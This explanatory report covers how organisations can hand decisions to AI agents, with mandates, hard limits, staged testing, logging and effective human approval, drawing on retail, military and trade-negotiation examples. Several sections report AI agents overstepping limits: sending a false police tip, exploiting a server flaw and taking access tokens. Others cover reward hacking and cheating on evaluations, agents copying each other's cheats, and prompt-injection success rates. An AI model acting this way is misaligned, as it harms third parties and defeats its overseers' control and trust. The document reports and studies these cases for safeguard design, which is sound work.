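| Random choices | 15% | 38.4 | 9% |
| Fixed rules | 35% | 46.9 | 28% |
| Plain model | 75% | 57.1 | 44% |
| Model that remembers earlier talks | 80% | 60.2 | 55% |
| TACTIC, which learns from executed deals | 85% | 68.8 | 71% |

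Kong and colleagues conclude that the agreement rate is a poor guide to value. Their results support the milder claim that the agreement rate puts the five agents in the same order as the index but does not show how far apart they are. The plain model reached agreement 40 percentage points more often than fixed rules, and its index was about 10 points higher. TACTIC reached agreement only 10 percentage points more often than the plain model, but its index was nearly 12 points higher.

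One pair of examples shows where the difference came from. In both, a country started 24% short of its export target for machinery. In the first, a fluent agent won broad promises of market access. These either broke the simulation's rules or changed too little, and the shortfall fell only to 21%. In the second, the agent asked for a specific increase in its share of trade and offered a specific tariff cut, and the shortfall fell to 10%. A ministry could check an agent's draft the same way, by asking which tariff line or quota each sentence would change.

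TACTIC records what each deal delivered and how reliable each partner was, then adjusts its next offers. In a separate test of 20 consecutive five-year games, its index rose from 58.2 in the first three games to 73.2 in the last three. A version that kept no memory between games also rose, from 58.4 to 65.2, perhaps because the later games happened to be easier. The 8-point gap between the two versions in the last three games is therefore a fairer measure of what TACTIC learned than its full 15-point rise.

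Those 20 games cover 100 years of simulated trade. A ministry that signs an agreement every few years cannot learn that quickly from its own experience, although an agent might learn from records of the results of hundreds of past agreements. TACTIC's index also fell less than the plain model's when the main energy exporter lost half its capacity, by 25% compared with 42%.

Kong and colleagues designed both the simulation and the winning agent, and they warn that the two may be too well matched. Different weights in the index might also change the ranking. The simulation leaves out domestic politics, which is Putnam's second table. Its countries have no parliaments, farmers or elections, and a signed deal takes effect without ratification. TACTIC therefore learned to make deals that ports and factories could carry out, but a trade minister also needs deals that can win approval at home.

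### Gains and risks for smaller states

The case for giving these tools to poorer states is strong because they have the fewest negotiators but face the same volume of documents. Climate talks can involve more than 120 agenda items and 100,000 pages. In July 2025, negotiators from nine African countries used AI to organise their priorities and find common ground before such talks. The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* reports that this cut their coordination time by 60%. This is weak evidence, because the founders of the company that makes the tool wrote the article and the figure comes from feedback after the session. Still, a delegation of three clearly benefits from being able to search 500 agreements in an afternoon.

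Whether AI narrows the gap depends on who gets it. IPS's *AI Helping Modernize Trade Across Asia and the Pacific* (2026) reports that use of AI in customs and other trade procedures is below 15% across the economies surveyed, and as low as 1% in one subregion. WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025) estimates that AI could raise incomes by 2040 by 14% in rich economies but 8% in poorer ones that fail to catch up. Neither figure is about negotiation, but countries that lack AI in customs will probably lack it in their trade ministries too. Larger countries can also buy stronger models, and in tests between companies' agents, the side with the weaker model usually got a worse price.

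Leaks are the most obvious danger. A ministry that sends its draft position to a foreign company's servers has to trust the company, its staff and the government that regulates it. That government may be the one the ministry is negotiating with. Removing the country's name from the draft may not help much, because the models in *TRADEVERSE* often identified countries from records without any names. The most useful information in the file for the other side would be the lowest acceptable cheese duty and the number of legislators who would vote for it.

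The other side may also try to mislead the agent by hiding instructions in a document it sends or publishing material that makes a bad offer look normal. When an audience member asked about this at the panel Digital Watch reported on, Ramos said users must keep testing the system against sources they trust. A small delegation may not have anyone free to do that. The panel also heard that in a survey of 5,000 public servants, only 26% said they understood their country's ethical rules on AI.

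Dependence causes a slower kind of harm. If officials stop learning how to read a tariff schedule because the agent does it, the country has no alternative when the supplier raises its price or the supplier's government cuts off access during a dispute. A ministry can run a freely downloadable model on its own computers, which protects its secrets and keeps the model available. It would still be limited by any gaps in what the model learned about countries like its own, and it would need people who can maintain the system.

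A small delegation can start before it has settled all of this. Past agreements, trade statistics and WTO minutes are public, so the delegation gives away little by having a foreign model search them, as long as it keeps its own plans out of the queries. Officials can then work out their limits and next offer on paper or on a machine the ministry controls.

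## Setting an agent's limits and testing it

Once an organisation has chosen a decision to hand over, it should write the agent's mandate and enforce the agent's limits in software. It should then run the agent alongside the people who do the job now, before any of the agent's choices take effect. After that, it can widen the agent's authority in stages, as long as it keeps logs and has decided in advance what would make it stop. A retailer can do all of this within months. Armed forces and trade ministries can follow most of the same steps, but they can't test their agents nearly as thoroughly.

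### Writing the mandate

This invented sample mandate is for an agent that buys cardboard boxes for a supermarket chain.

| Part | Mandate for buying boxes |
|---|---|
| Goal | Keep two to four weeks' supply in every warehouse at the lowest total cost, counting price, freight and storage |
| Allowed actions | Read stock and sales records, ask approved suppliers for quotes, place and cancel orders |
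| Limits | $5,000 per order and $10,000 per week; at most 60% of a quarter's boxes from one supplier |
| Forbidden | Signing contracts, lying to suppliers, discussing prices with competitors, changing its own limits |
| Ask the buyer first | If a price has risen by more than 10%, a supplier's bank details have changed, records conflict, or an action is not on the allowed list |
| If the buyer does not answer | Wait, and alert the head of purchasing after four hours |
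| Owner and expiry | Head of purchasing; expires after six months, or when the model, its instructions or its tools change |

The goal includes storage because an agent judged on price alone might fill the warehouses with cheap boxes. Without the weekly cap, the agent could get around the $5,000 limit by splitting a large order into several small ones. The 60% limit keeps it from gradually becoming dependent on one supplier.

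A list of forbidden acts will always have gaps, so the mandate also lists what the agent may do and requires it to refer everything else to a person. In October 2026, Anthropic reported unintended actions that its Claude models had taken on real websites. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes one case: Claude Haiku 4.5, while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms.

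A planning tool that only gives advice doesn't spend money or move anyone, so its mandate mainly governs what it shows the staff. For the brigade that has to take a bridge, the tool's goal would be to propose several courses of action that the available units could finish by Thursday. Its limits would specify which units, roads and data it may assume are available. It would have to mark every estimated figure, list the options it discarded, and ask for guidance when the order is ambiguous or no option works. It would not be allowed to send anything to the units.

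Because a trade delegation can't reduce its goal to one number, ministers would list their priorities and the concessions they might exchange for each. The agent could search treaties and suggest counter-offers, but not contact the other government or describe a position as official. The agent's mandate should expire after each round of talks, because support at home can change between rounds.

### Enforcing the limits

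An agent can break a clear instruction. In another of Anthropic's tests, Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form but submitted it several times, expecting another confirmation page. In most of the reported cases, a model met an obstacle and worked around it instead of stopping. When a university's analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a script on the server and used it to run its own commands. Claude Mythos 5 took access tokens from a file that a local government's map sends to every browser, then used them to query data that normally costs money.

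Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, though Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* reports that Anthropic's detection and blocking tools stopped every reported case when the company tested them. That is encouraging, but known cases are easier to block than new ones. Anthropic thinks training alone may not prevent unintended actions, so it also wants restricted access and continuous monitoring.

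The supermarket chain should therefore put its caps in the purchasing system, which would reject a $6,000 order whatever reason the agent gave. The agent also needs its own account, without permission to sign contracts, edit the supplier list or raise the caps. The map case is a reason to enforce limits in the system that holds the data, because hiding a button does not stop an agent that can query the database directly.

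Budget caps made ordering agents steadier in the Beer Game, but software can't enforce every line of a mandate. For example, it can't reliably tell whether an agent invented a rival's quote, so a person has to read a sample of the agent's messages. The main hard limit on a military planning tool is that it can't connect to the systems that issue orders. The main hard limits on a trade delegation's agent are that it can't see the ministers' minimum terms or send messages outside the ministry.

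### Running the agent without effect

In a shadow run, the agent gets the same information as the buyer at the same time and records what it would have ordered, but only the buyer's order goes out. When the two orders differ, someone else should judge which was better without knowing who made it. Otherwise the test only measures how well the agent imitates the buyer, including the buyer's mistakes.

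It should also count different kinds of disagreement separately. Utah lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly figures on how often doctors agree with the AI's approvals and, separately, with its refusals. A wrong approval can harm a patient, while a wrong refusal may only cause a delay. A combined rate would hide a rise in wrong approvals. For boxes, the chain would count orders that were too large separately from orders that were too small.

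A shadow run, which records the agent's orders without placing them, can't reveal errors that build on each other, because the orders never change next week's stock and suppliers never respond to them. A simulation can reveal such errors but leaves out much of what suppliers do, so a company should use both before letting the agent place a real order.

Testing on last year's orders is faster, but the agent may find the answers. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it *solution contamination* when an agent solves a test with information it would not have in real use. An agent asked to order for a week in March might look up what the shops sold in April. A planning tool tested on an old exercise might find the report on how it ended. Someone has to check what the agent read, though NIST warns that its own reviews may miss some cases.

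The chain should also give the agent the same cases many times, since ordering agents and crisis advisers have both changed their answers between runs. If an agent makes a dangerous choice in 5% of runs, 20 runs have a 64% chance of revealing it and 60 runs have a 95% chance. The best cases to repeat are those where a wrong answer would do the most harm, such as a supplier's collapse.

### How many clean trials are enough

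Suppose an agent has a probability p of failing on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is close to −ln(0.05) ÷ n, which is about 3/n. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. If it were any higher, 300 clean trials in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

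The table shows how long three organisations would need to collect enough clean trials.

| To show a failure rate below | Clean trials needed | Retailer, 10,000 orders a week | Air staff, one plan a day | Ministry, 60 trade offers a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 5 hours | 10 months | 5 years |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 2 days | 8 years | 50 years |
| 0.04% | 7,500 | 5 days | 21 years | 125 years |

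A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so an agent that failed once would need about 4,700 trials to show a failure rate below 0.1%. The break-even rate for the decision determines which row of the table an organisation needs.

The retailer's times are too optimistic, because its orders are not fully independent and it has to wait for deliveries to learn which were right. If 3,000 orders rely on the price lists of 60 suppliers, and misreading a list spoils every order from that supplier, the retailer has closer to 60 trials than 3,000, and the bound is 5%. Running 150 cases 20 times each doesn't produce 3,000 independent trials either. A new model version may fail in new ways, so the count should start again after an upgrade. Even so, a large retailer could collect enough evidence in a few months.

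An air staff would need eight years of daily plans to reach 0.1%, and by then it would have replaced the model many times. The staff can add exercises and simulated battles, but those test the agent against an imitation of the enemy. Wars and treaties are too rare and too different from one another to serve as repeated trials.

### Testing without agreed answers

Even a ministry with 3,000 trials would struggle to score them. Pozniak and Sania point out that governments hide what they want and try to mislead each other about it, and that nobody can observe what would have happened if a state had acted differently. The possible moves are also unlimited, since a negotiation can dissolve the institutions that enforce the rules. Governments can't try out an agent in a real crisis the way a company tries software on a few customers.

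Few researchers have attempted such tests. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 records, nearly all of them papers, published between 2018 and April 2026. They found 12 that directly evaluate AI for foreign policy or use a close substitute, about 0.015% of the total. Five deal with real-world matters such as territorial disputes and military advice, and the other seven use games such as Diplomacy and Civilization. The count is somewhat low, though even five times as many papers would be very few. It relies on titles and abstracts, and omits an earlier benchmark of foreign-policy decisions by Jensen and colleagues that Pozniak and Sania themselves cite. Governments may also have classified tests.

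Pozniak and Sania propose testing each of their five bounded tasks separately and leaving people to recombine the results. Researchers would write a card for each task. The card for detecting signs of escalation would describe the scenario, the signals, the ways those signals could mislead, and the conditions under which the system should be uncertain. The scoring rules would separate what a test can measure directly from what experts must judge and what nobody can settle.

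A trade ministry could, for example, plant 300 contradictions in old treaty texts and ask the agent to find them. If it found all 300, it would probably miss fewer than 1% of contradictions of that kind. The test would take days instead of decades, but planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

Parts of an agent's work that pass testing separately can still fail when combined. If the agent's analysis of the other country's politics leaves out a dairy lobby that can block ratification, every option based on that analysis may be useless, however well drafted. Whoever recombines the parts has to look for such gaps. Pozniak and Sania also want tests to compare people alone, the agent alone and the two together, which would show whether the people are catching the agent's mistakes.

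Some critics oppose any benchmarks for foreign policy because they think a score oversimplifies political judgement. Pozniak and Sania agree that ranking models on diplomacy as a whole would be of little use, but they defend tests of narrow tasks. They are right to do so, since whether an agent quoted a clause correctly is not a political question.

### Cheating and manipulation

A clean record means little if the agent passed by cheating. *Reward hacking* is getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading, and it may make an agent appear to have completed a difficult task when it hasn't. For instance, a purchasing agent judged on late deliveries might change the promised dates. UK AISI, which tests AI for the British government, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

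Cheating rates vary widely between AI models. In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026), an American AI security company, launched a public tracker of its own tests. It funds these tests itself but also runs private evaluations for AI developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports cheating rates over 25 scenarios ranging from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1%.

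Gray Swan argues in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that even a low rate of cheating can matter, because agents get chances to cheat many times a day. Suppose an agent could cheat on 100 of a retailer's 10,000 weekly orders. If the test rates carried over, the best model would cheat on about one order a week and the worst would cheat on 63.

IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on CheatBench, a test from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate at 11%, and the next lowest was 39%. A company can use such figures to rule out the worst models, but it has to measure the rate on its own tasks because the results may not carry over.

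Agents also pick up cheating from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass, and instructions that forbade cheating. Among agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw one in the team's record cheated.

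Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and all the tasks were programming, so the experiments don't show how readily purchasing agents would copy one another. A company that plans to use several agents should still test them together, with the shared records they will use. If it finds a cheat, it should move it from those records to a log that only people read, then restart the agents. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the same conversation cheated again. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% for agents that had started with an empty record.

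A counterpart can also manipulate an agent into overstepping its mandate. Gray Swan measured how often prompt injection, the trick that Inject+Voss used, worked within 15 attempts. iAfrica reports rates from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for one of Nvidia's open models. A hostile supplier or foreign ministry can make more than 15 attempts. The organisation should test the agent by trying to mislead it before an opponent does, and should rely on hard limits to contain the attempts that succeed.

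### Widening authority in stages

Utah's medical pilots are a public example of a staged handover. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began using AI to issue new prescriptions for acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes the stages. A doctor has to clear each of the AI's prescriptions until it has served 100 patients. The AI then prescribes for another 400 on its own, and a doctor looks over those prescriptions every week. After that, a doctor checks at least 10% of them once a month. The pilot moves from approval to supervised action and then close to unsupervised action.

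If 100 patients had no serious errors, the 3/n rule would put the serious error rate below 3%. With 500 patients, it would put the rate below 0.6%. That may be enough evidence for creams whose usual side effects are redness and peeling, but not for a drug that could kill someone. The final stage also detects faults slowly. If Nolla issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% had the same fault, checking 100 of them would give a 63% chance of finding at least one faulty prescription.

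Other limits reduce the harm an error could cause. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that the pilot excludes severe acne, oral drugs and pregnant patients, and that Nolla must report adverse events within 24 hours.

An agent should advance to each new stage only when its results justify it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a tool ordinarily has to reach a set rate of agreement with doctors before it moves to lighter monitoring, and that missing a benchmark stops its advance. Doctronic's AI could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but Utah now requires 250 within each group of medicines. A retailer should likewise count orders separately for each type of product, because 3,000 error-free orders for boxes are little evidence of how an agent would order fresh fish.

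Doctronic's pilot was still in its first stage after five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Doctors who work for the company had agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew a prescription. Utah has begun an independent review.

Utah's medical licensing board protested that nobody had consulted it about Doctronic's pilot and warned that the pilot put residents at risk. The state kept the pilot but removed two drugs from it. A doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews in Nolla's pilot. A company should likewise have someone outside the team that bought the agent decide when it is ready for more authority.

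The box-buying agent might start with a month-long shadow run, then need approval for its next 500 orders. If those went well, it could place orders of up to $1,000 under supervision, and of up to $5,000 after 3,000 orders without a serious error. A planning tool or trade agent would take on new tasks instead of larger orders. The planning tool might begin by checking fuel tables and move on to convoy schedules, while the trade agent might begin by matching product codes and move on to draft clauses. Both would still only advise on which course of action to choose or what offer to make.

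### Logs and stopping

A log is useful only if somebody reads it. Haiku 4.5 sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026, but Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September. The police department called that delay unacceptable. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, which evaluates AI systems, includes no case in which an agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident in the collection. However, investigators would be less likely to find an incident if the agent had erased the evidence.

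The log should record what information the agent had, which model version and instructions it used, what it did, and who approved it. The agent must not be able to edit the log. The agent's explanations of its actions are worth keeping too, but as Vaid notes, a model's written reasoning can leave out the real causes of its behaviour.

The organisation should write down its stopping conditions before the agent starts, when nobody yet has a reason to excuse poor results. The supermarket chain might stop the box-buying agent immediately if it tried to bypass a hard limit or lied to a supplier, and require approval for its orders again if buyers had to correct more than 2% of them in a week. A military staff might withdraw a planning tool that presented an invented figure as fact. A trade ministry might stop using an agent if any of its drafts reached the other side without clearance.

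After the chain stops the agent, it will still need boxes the next morning, so it should keep a simple reorder rule ready, along with a buyer who knows the suppliers. It also has to find and cancel any bad orders the agent has already sent. The chain should rehearse this on an ordinary day by switching the agent off without warning and checking whether the warehouses still get their boxes.

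## Keeping human approval effective

Hard limits stop an order that is too large, but many bad decisions fall within the limits. Organisations usually rely on a person to catch those. Suppose the supermarket chain's agent proposes sending 400 cases of pasta to a shop that normally takes 40, and a buyer must approve or refuse the order.

### What the buyer needs

The buyer needs enough time to find out whether a large order reflects a promotion the shop has planned or a zero the agent has added by mistake. This requires a source the agent did not write, such as the shop's stock count or promotions calendar. If the screen shows only the order and the agent's reasons, the buyer can check whether the reasons support the order but not whether they are true. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that language models give advice in the same voice in every field, so users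 with no checking procedure of their own have little to judge it by. A skilled buyer has an advantage because they can see that 400 cases looks wrong before opening any file.

The buyer must also be able to refuse an order, and there must be a workable fallback when they do. If a refusal leaves the shop without pasta because nobody has time to write another order, the buyer will approve doubtful orders.

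Refusing an order should be no harder for the buyer than approving it. A manager who ranks buyers by orders cleared per hour rewards them for approving without checking. Paperwork can also discourage refusals. In September 2026, the Pentagon told its offices to speed up permission to field and use counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that any official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which goes to a joint task force. There is good reason to treat delay as a risk, since drones can attack an undefended base while officials deliberate. But unless approvals also need a signed explanation, an official who is unsure will find it easier to approve.

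### How people respond to a machine's advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when their own information should make them doubt it. It leads them to act on wrong advice and to miss problems that the machine did not flag. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recounts a 1999 flight experiment in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less with the automation. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer.

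*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person judged whether ten aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. They gave their own answer, usually saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

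On the easier items, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

Military training may explain the gap, but the experiment cannot prove it because the groups also differed in other ways. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI chatbots had become familiar. The cadets also averaged 77% in practice. The civilians averaged 52%, about what they would get by guessing, and people who are guessing lose little by taking the machine's answer.

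Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make needless distrust far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably much too high. About 44% of the cadets' trials came with AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easy items each would produce about 520 such trials, close to the 516 used in the calculation. The calculation therefore seems to include people who had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch.

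Needless distrust of an automated system can kill people. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

The cadets switched answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6% when they described it as still in training. The description made little difference to the civilians. A company could similarly help its buyers judge when to trust an agent by showing them the agent's measured error rate for each type of order.

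A more accurate agent can make its reviewers worse at catching errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose an agent gets 5% of orders wrong and buyers catch 80% of the errors, so 1% of orders go out wrong. If an upgrade cuts the agent's error rate to 2% but the buyers relax and catch only 40% of the errors, 1.2% of orders go out wrong.

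Reviewers may also lose the skill to judge work they no longer do, though the evidence for this is thinner. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research on office work in which people given fluent AI help felt they understood a subject when they had learned the least. This finding applies more to a junior planner who never learns to draft a plan than to an experienced one who forgets how. The West Point survey took about 12 minutes, so it cannot show what happens to an officer who spends three years approving an agent's plans.

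### Seventy-two seconds

The time available for each approval is easy to calculate. Take the two figures reported for Maven, the US military's targeting system: 1,000 recommendations an hour and about 20 staff. If those 20 people did nothing but review:

Time per item = 20 reviewers × 3,600 seconds ÷ 1,000 items = 72 seconds

SoylentNews repeats two figures about Maven that come from different reports. The figure of 1,000 recommendations an hour is a claim by the head of a US intelligence agency about what Maven can do. The figure of 20 people describes an Army corps's earlier use of it. Nobody has reported 20 people reviewing 1,000 recommendations in an hour.

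Suppose that 1% of the recommendations are wrong and the reviewers catch half of those. Both figures are invented. Ten wrong recommendations arrive each hour and five get through, or 120 a day. Hurried reviewers will also reject some good recommendations. If they reject 2% of the 990 good ones each hour, that is about 20 an hour.

Actual use may be much slower than the peak rate. SoylentNews also reports that Maven helped process 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Twenty people on duty throughout could have spent nearly 29 minutes on each target if the targets arrived evenly and the staff had no other work.

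### Five ways to organise approval

The table shows different ways the same 20 reviewers can spend their hour. Its figures are based on the assumptions that 1% of items are wrong, a 72-second check catches half of all errors, and a 12-minute check catches 90%.

| Design | Items checked per hour | Time for each | Wrong items that get through per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every item | 1,000 | 72 seconds | 5 |
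| Approve exceptions, when software flags 7 of the 10 errors | 100 | 12 minutes | 3.7 |
| Approve exceptions, when software flags 4 of the 10 errors | 100 | 12 minutes | 6.4 |
| Check a random sample | 100 | 12 minutes | 9.1 |
| Slow the system to 100 items and approve each | 100 | 12 minutes | 0.1 |

When people must approve every item, no type of error bypasses them altogether. This works well when there are few decisions. If the system makes 1,000 recommendations an hour, the organisation would do better to slow it to 100, provided it can do without the other 900.

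Requiring approval only for exceptions gives people more time for the cases that need it, but in this example it beats requiring approval for everything only if the flagged items contain at least 56% of the errors. An agent that flags only its low-confidence outputs will miss the errors it makes with high confidence. Flagging items by how much harm an error could do is safer. The Pentagon used this approach in a software policy that took effect in September 2026. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that all AI-written code must go through code review and security testing, and that a person must also approve AI changes to functions critical to safety or security.

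Reviewing a random sample of the agent's decisions stops few errors, but it lets the team estimate how many the agent makes. It is also the only way to find out which errors the flags miss, so a team that reviews flagged decisions should spend part of each hour on unflagged ones. Random sampling alone is suitable for decisions that the organisation can easily reverse.

Another design has people write down their own judgement before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* notes that this reduces over-reliance. Everyone in the West Point experiment answered before seeing advice, so it does not show how much this helped, and its error rates might have been higher otherwise. Forming an independent judgement can take as long as doing the whole job, so the design best suits a few large decisions, such as a course of action or a tariff offer. A rough estimate takes less time, and a buyer who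 writes "about 40" before the screen shows 400 will notice the difference. The chain could hide the agent's answer on one order in 20, which would also keep its buyers in practice.

Explanations from the agent are not a reliable way to keep human approval effective. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A reviewer can quickly check "the supplier's price list shows $0.93", while checking "market conditions favour buying early" could take much longer.

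The organisation can also appoint a second person or system to argue against each important recommendation. People hesitate to object to a plan their superior likes, but an appointed critic has permission to. A second AI model is cheaper but may share the first one's blind spots, as happened when Anthropic appointed an agent as chief executive of its shop. It may also defer to a tool's assurances, as people do. *Trusting the Tool* investigates this possibility in models that check software for security flaws. Reviewers will learn to ignore any critic, human or AI, that objects to everything. The organisation should record how often an objection changed a decision and whether the change was right.

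An organisation has to measure how many errors its reviewers catch, whichever approval design it uses. A company could add 20 deliberately bad orders to a month's work and block them from reaching suppliers. If its reviewers catch 10, their true catch rate is probably between 27% and 73%, so getting a precise figure would take several months. Armed forces should plant errors only in exercises.

### Supply planning without approval for each action

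Some companies have decided that waiting for a person takes too long. In Supply Chain Management Review's *From human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop* (2026), Venkatachalam and Narayanan describe planners who run their software on a schedule, and propose agents that replan whenever something happens while people remain accountable for the decisions. BCG's *How AI Agents Are Transforming Supply Chains* gives an example in which a supplier misses a delivery. Staff scramble for a replacement and adjust their forecasts a week later, when it is too late to change the decisions that depended on them.

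The cost of human approval includes the profit lost while waiting for it. Suppose a shop loses $500 of profit for each day without a popular product. An agent could send stock from another shop immediately, but approval takes a day. If a mistaken transfer costs $2,000 and approval catches 80% of mistakes, approval saves an average of $1,600 times the error rate per transfer. This exceeds the $500 cost of the delay only if the agent is wrong more than 31% of the time. If a planner could answer within one hour of a ten-hour trading day, the delay would cost $50 and approval would be worthwhile at any error rate above about 3%. The company may therefore gain more by speeding up approval than by removing it.

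Under supervised action, the planner has to notice a mistake in time to stop it. Suppose trucks leave 20 minutes after the agent books them and the planner looks at the screen once an hour. Two-thirds of the trucks will have left before anyone looks, so those transfers are unsupervised in practice.

Evidence on the results of dropping human approval comes mostly from people who sell or promote the change. BCG, a consultancy, reports that administration costs fell by 40% to 60% in one case. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Turns Supply Planning Into a Continuous, Autonomous System* puts the saving on expedited shipping at up to 5%. Neither figure shows how much of the saving came from dropping approval or how many mistakes followed. Other firms chose constrained autonomy over full automation after early pilots brought no measurable benefit, according to a February 2026 article listed in Supply Chain Management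 Review's *AI Agents*.

### Rules on human judgement over force

Military commanders also have to choose between acting quickly and reviewing decisions carefully, with lives at stake. A ship's crew facing a volley of missiles may not have time to review each defensive shot, while approving a target list too quickly could lead to bombing the wrong building. American rules try to account for both dangers, and they allow more delegation than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests.

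The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that "appropriate" has no fixed meaning and that judgment need not involve manual control of the weapon. US policy does not ban autonomous weapons, but some need extra approval from senior officials.

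| Type of weapon | Loosest degree of delegation | Extra approval by senior officials? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks only targets that an operator has selected | Approval | No |
| Operator can halt it, and it attacks equipment to defend crewed bases and vehicles from sudden or massed attack, or to defend deployed drones | Supervised action | No |
| Operator can halt it, other uses | Supervised action | Before development and again before fielding |
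| Selects and attacks targets by itself once activated | Unsupervised action | Before development and again before fielding |

Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic means against equipment do not need the extra approval, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it when there is an urgent military need.

The top row even covers systems in which software finds the targets, ranks them and times the shot, as long as an operator decides which ones to attack. The definition sets no minimum time for that decision, so an operator who accepts the top target on a list after two seconds has still selected it. Other parts of the directive require training, realistic testing and appropriate care, but they leave the pace of review to commanders.

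The directive covers only weapon systems, but CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that links detecting a target to striking it should count as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring targeting tools under the directive's testing rules.

In June 2026, the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, and no update had become public by early December. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon, warning against a rushed revision that would shorten testing or limit human judgement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tightening the existing definitions, because people routinely confuse degrees of autonomy.

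NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports on a revision to the Pentagon's guidance on choosing targets, approved in April. The revision describes current practice as a human initiating each action. It foresees a move to supervised action, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both the response and the revision can be true, because the new passage is about the future.

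Congress has chosen to require disclosure rather than prohibit delegation. Section 1061 of the 2026 defence act, reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it waives the directive's requirements. Earlier acts require notice of any change to the directive within 30 days and an annual report on autonomous weapons through 2029. These provisions permit all four degrees of delegation but make it harder to loosen the rules without Congress knowing.

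International texts are weaker still. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, with Russia, North Korea and Belarus against. The resolution is not binding, so it forbids none of the four degrees. A 2023 political declaration on military AI, which 58 states had endorsed by late 2024, urges states to train the people who use or approve military AI to be less prone to automation bias, but it does not specify which decisions need their approval.

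The clearest promises to keep humans in control are about the use of nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues note that the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan have made such a promise in some form. Israel and North Korea are the only nuclear-armed states not on that list. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the same principle in Lima in November 2024, in a statement that China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* describes as brief and non-binding.

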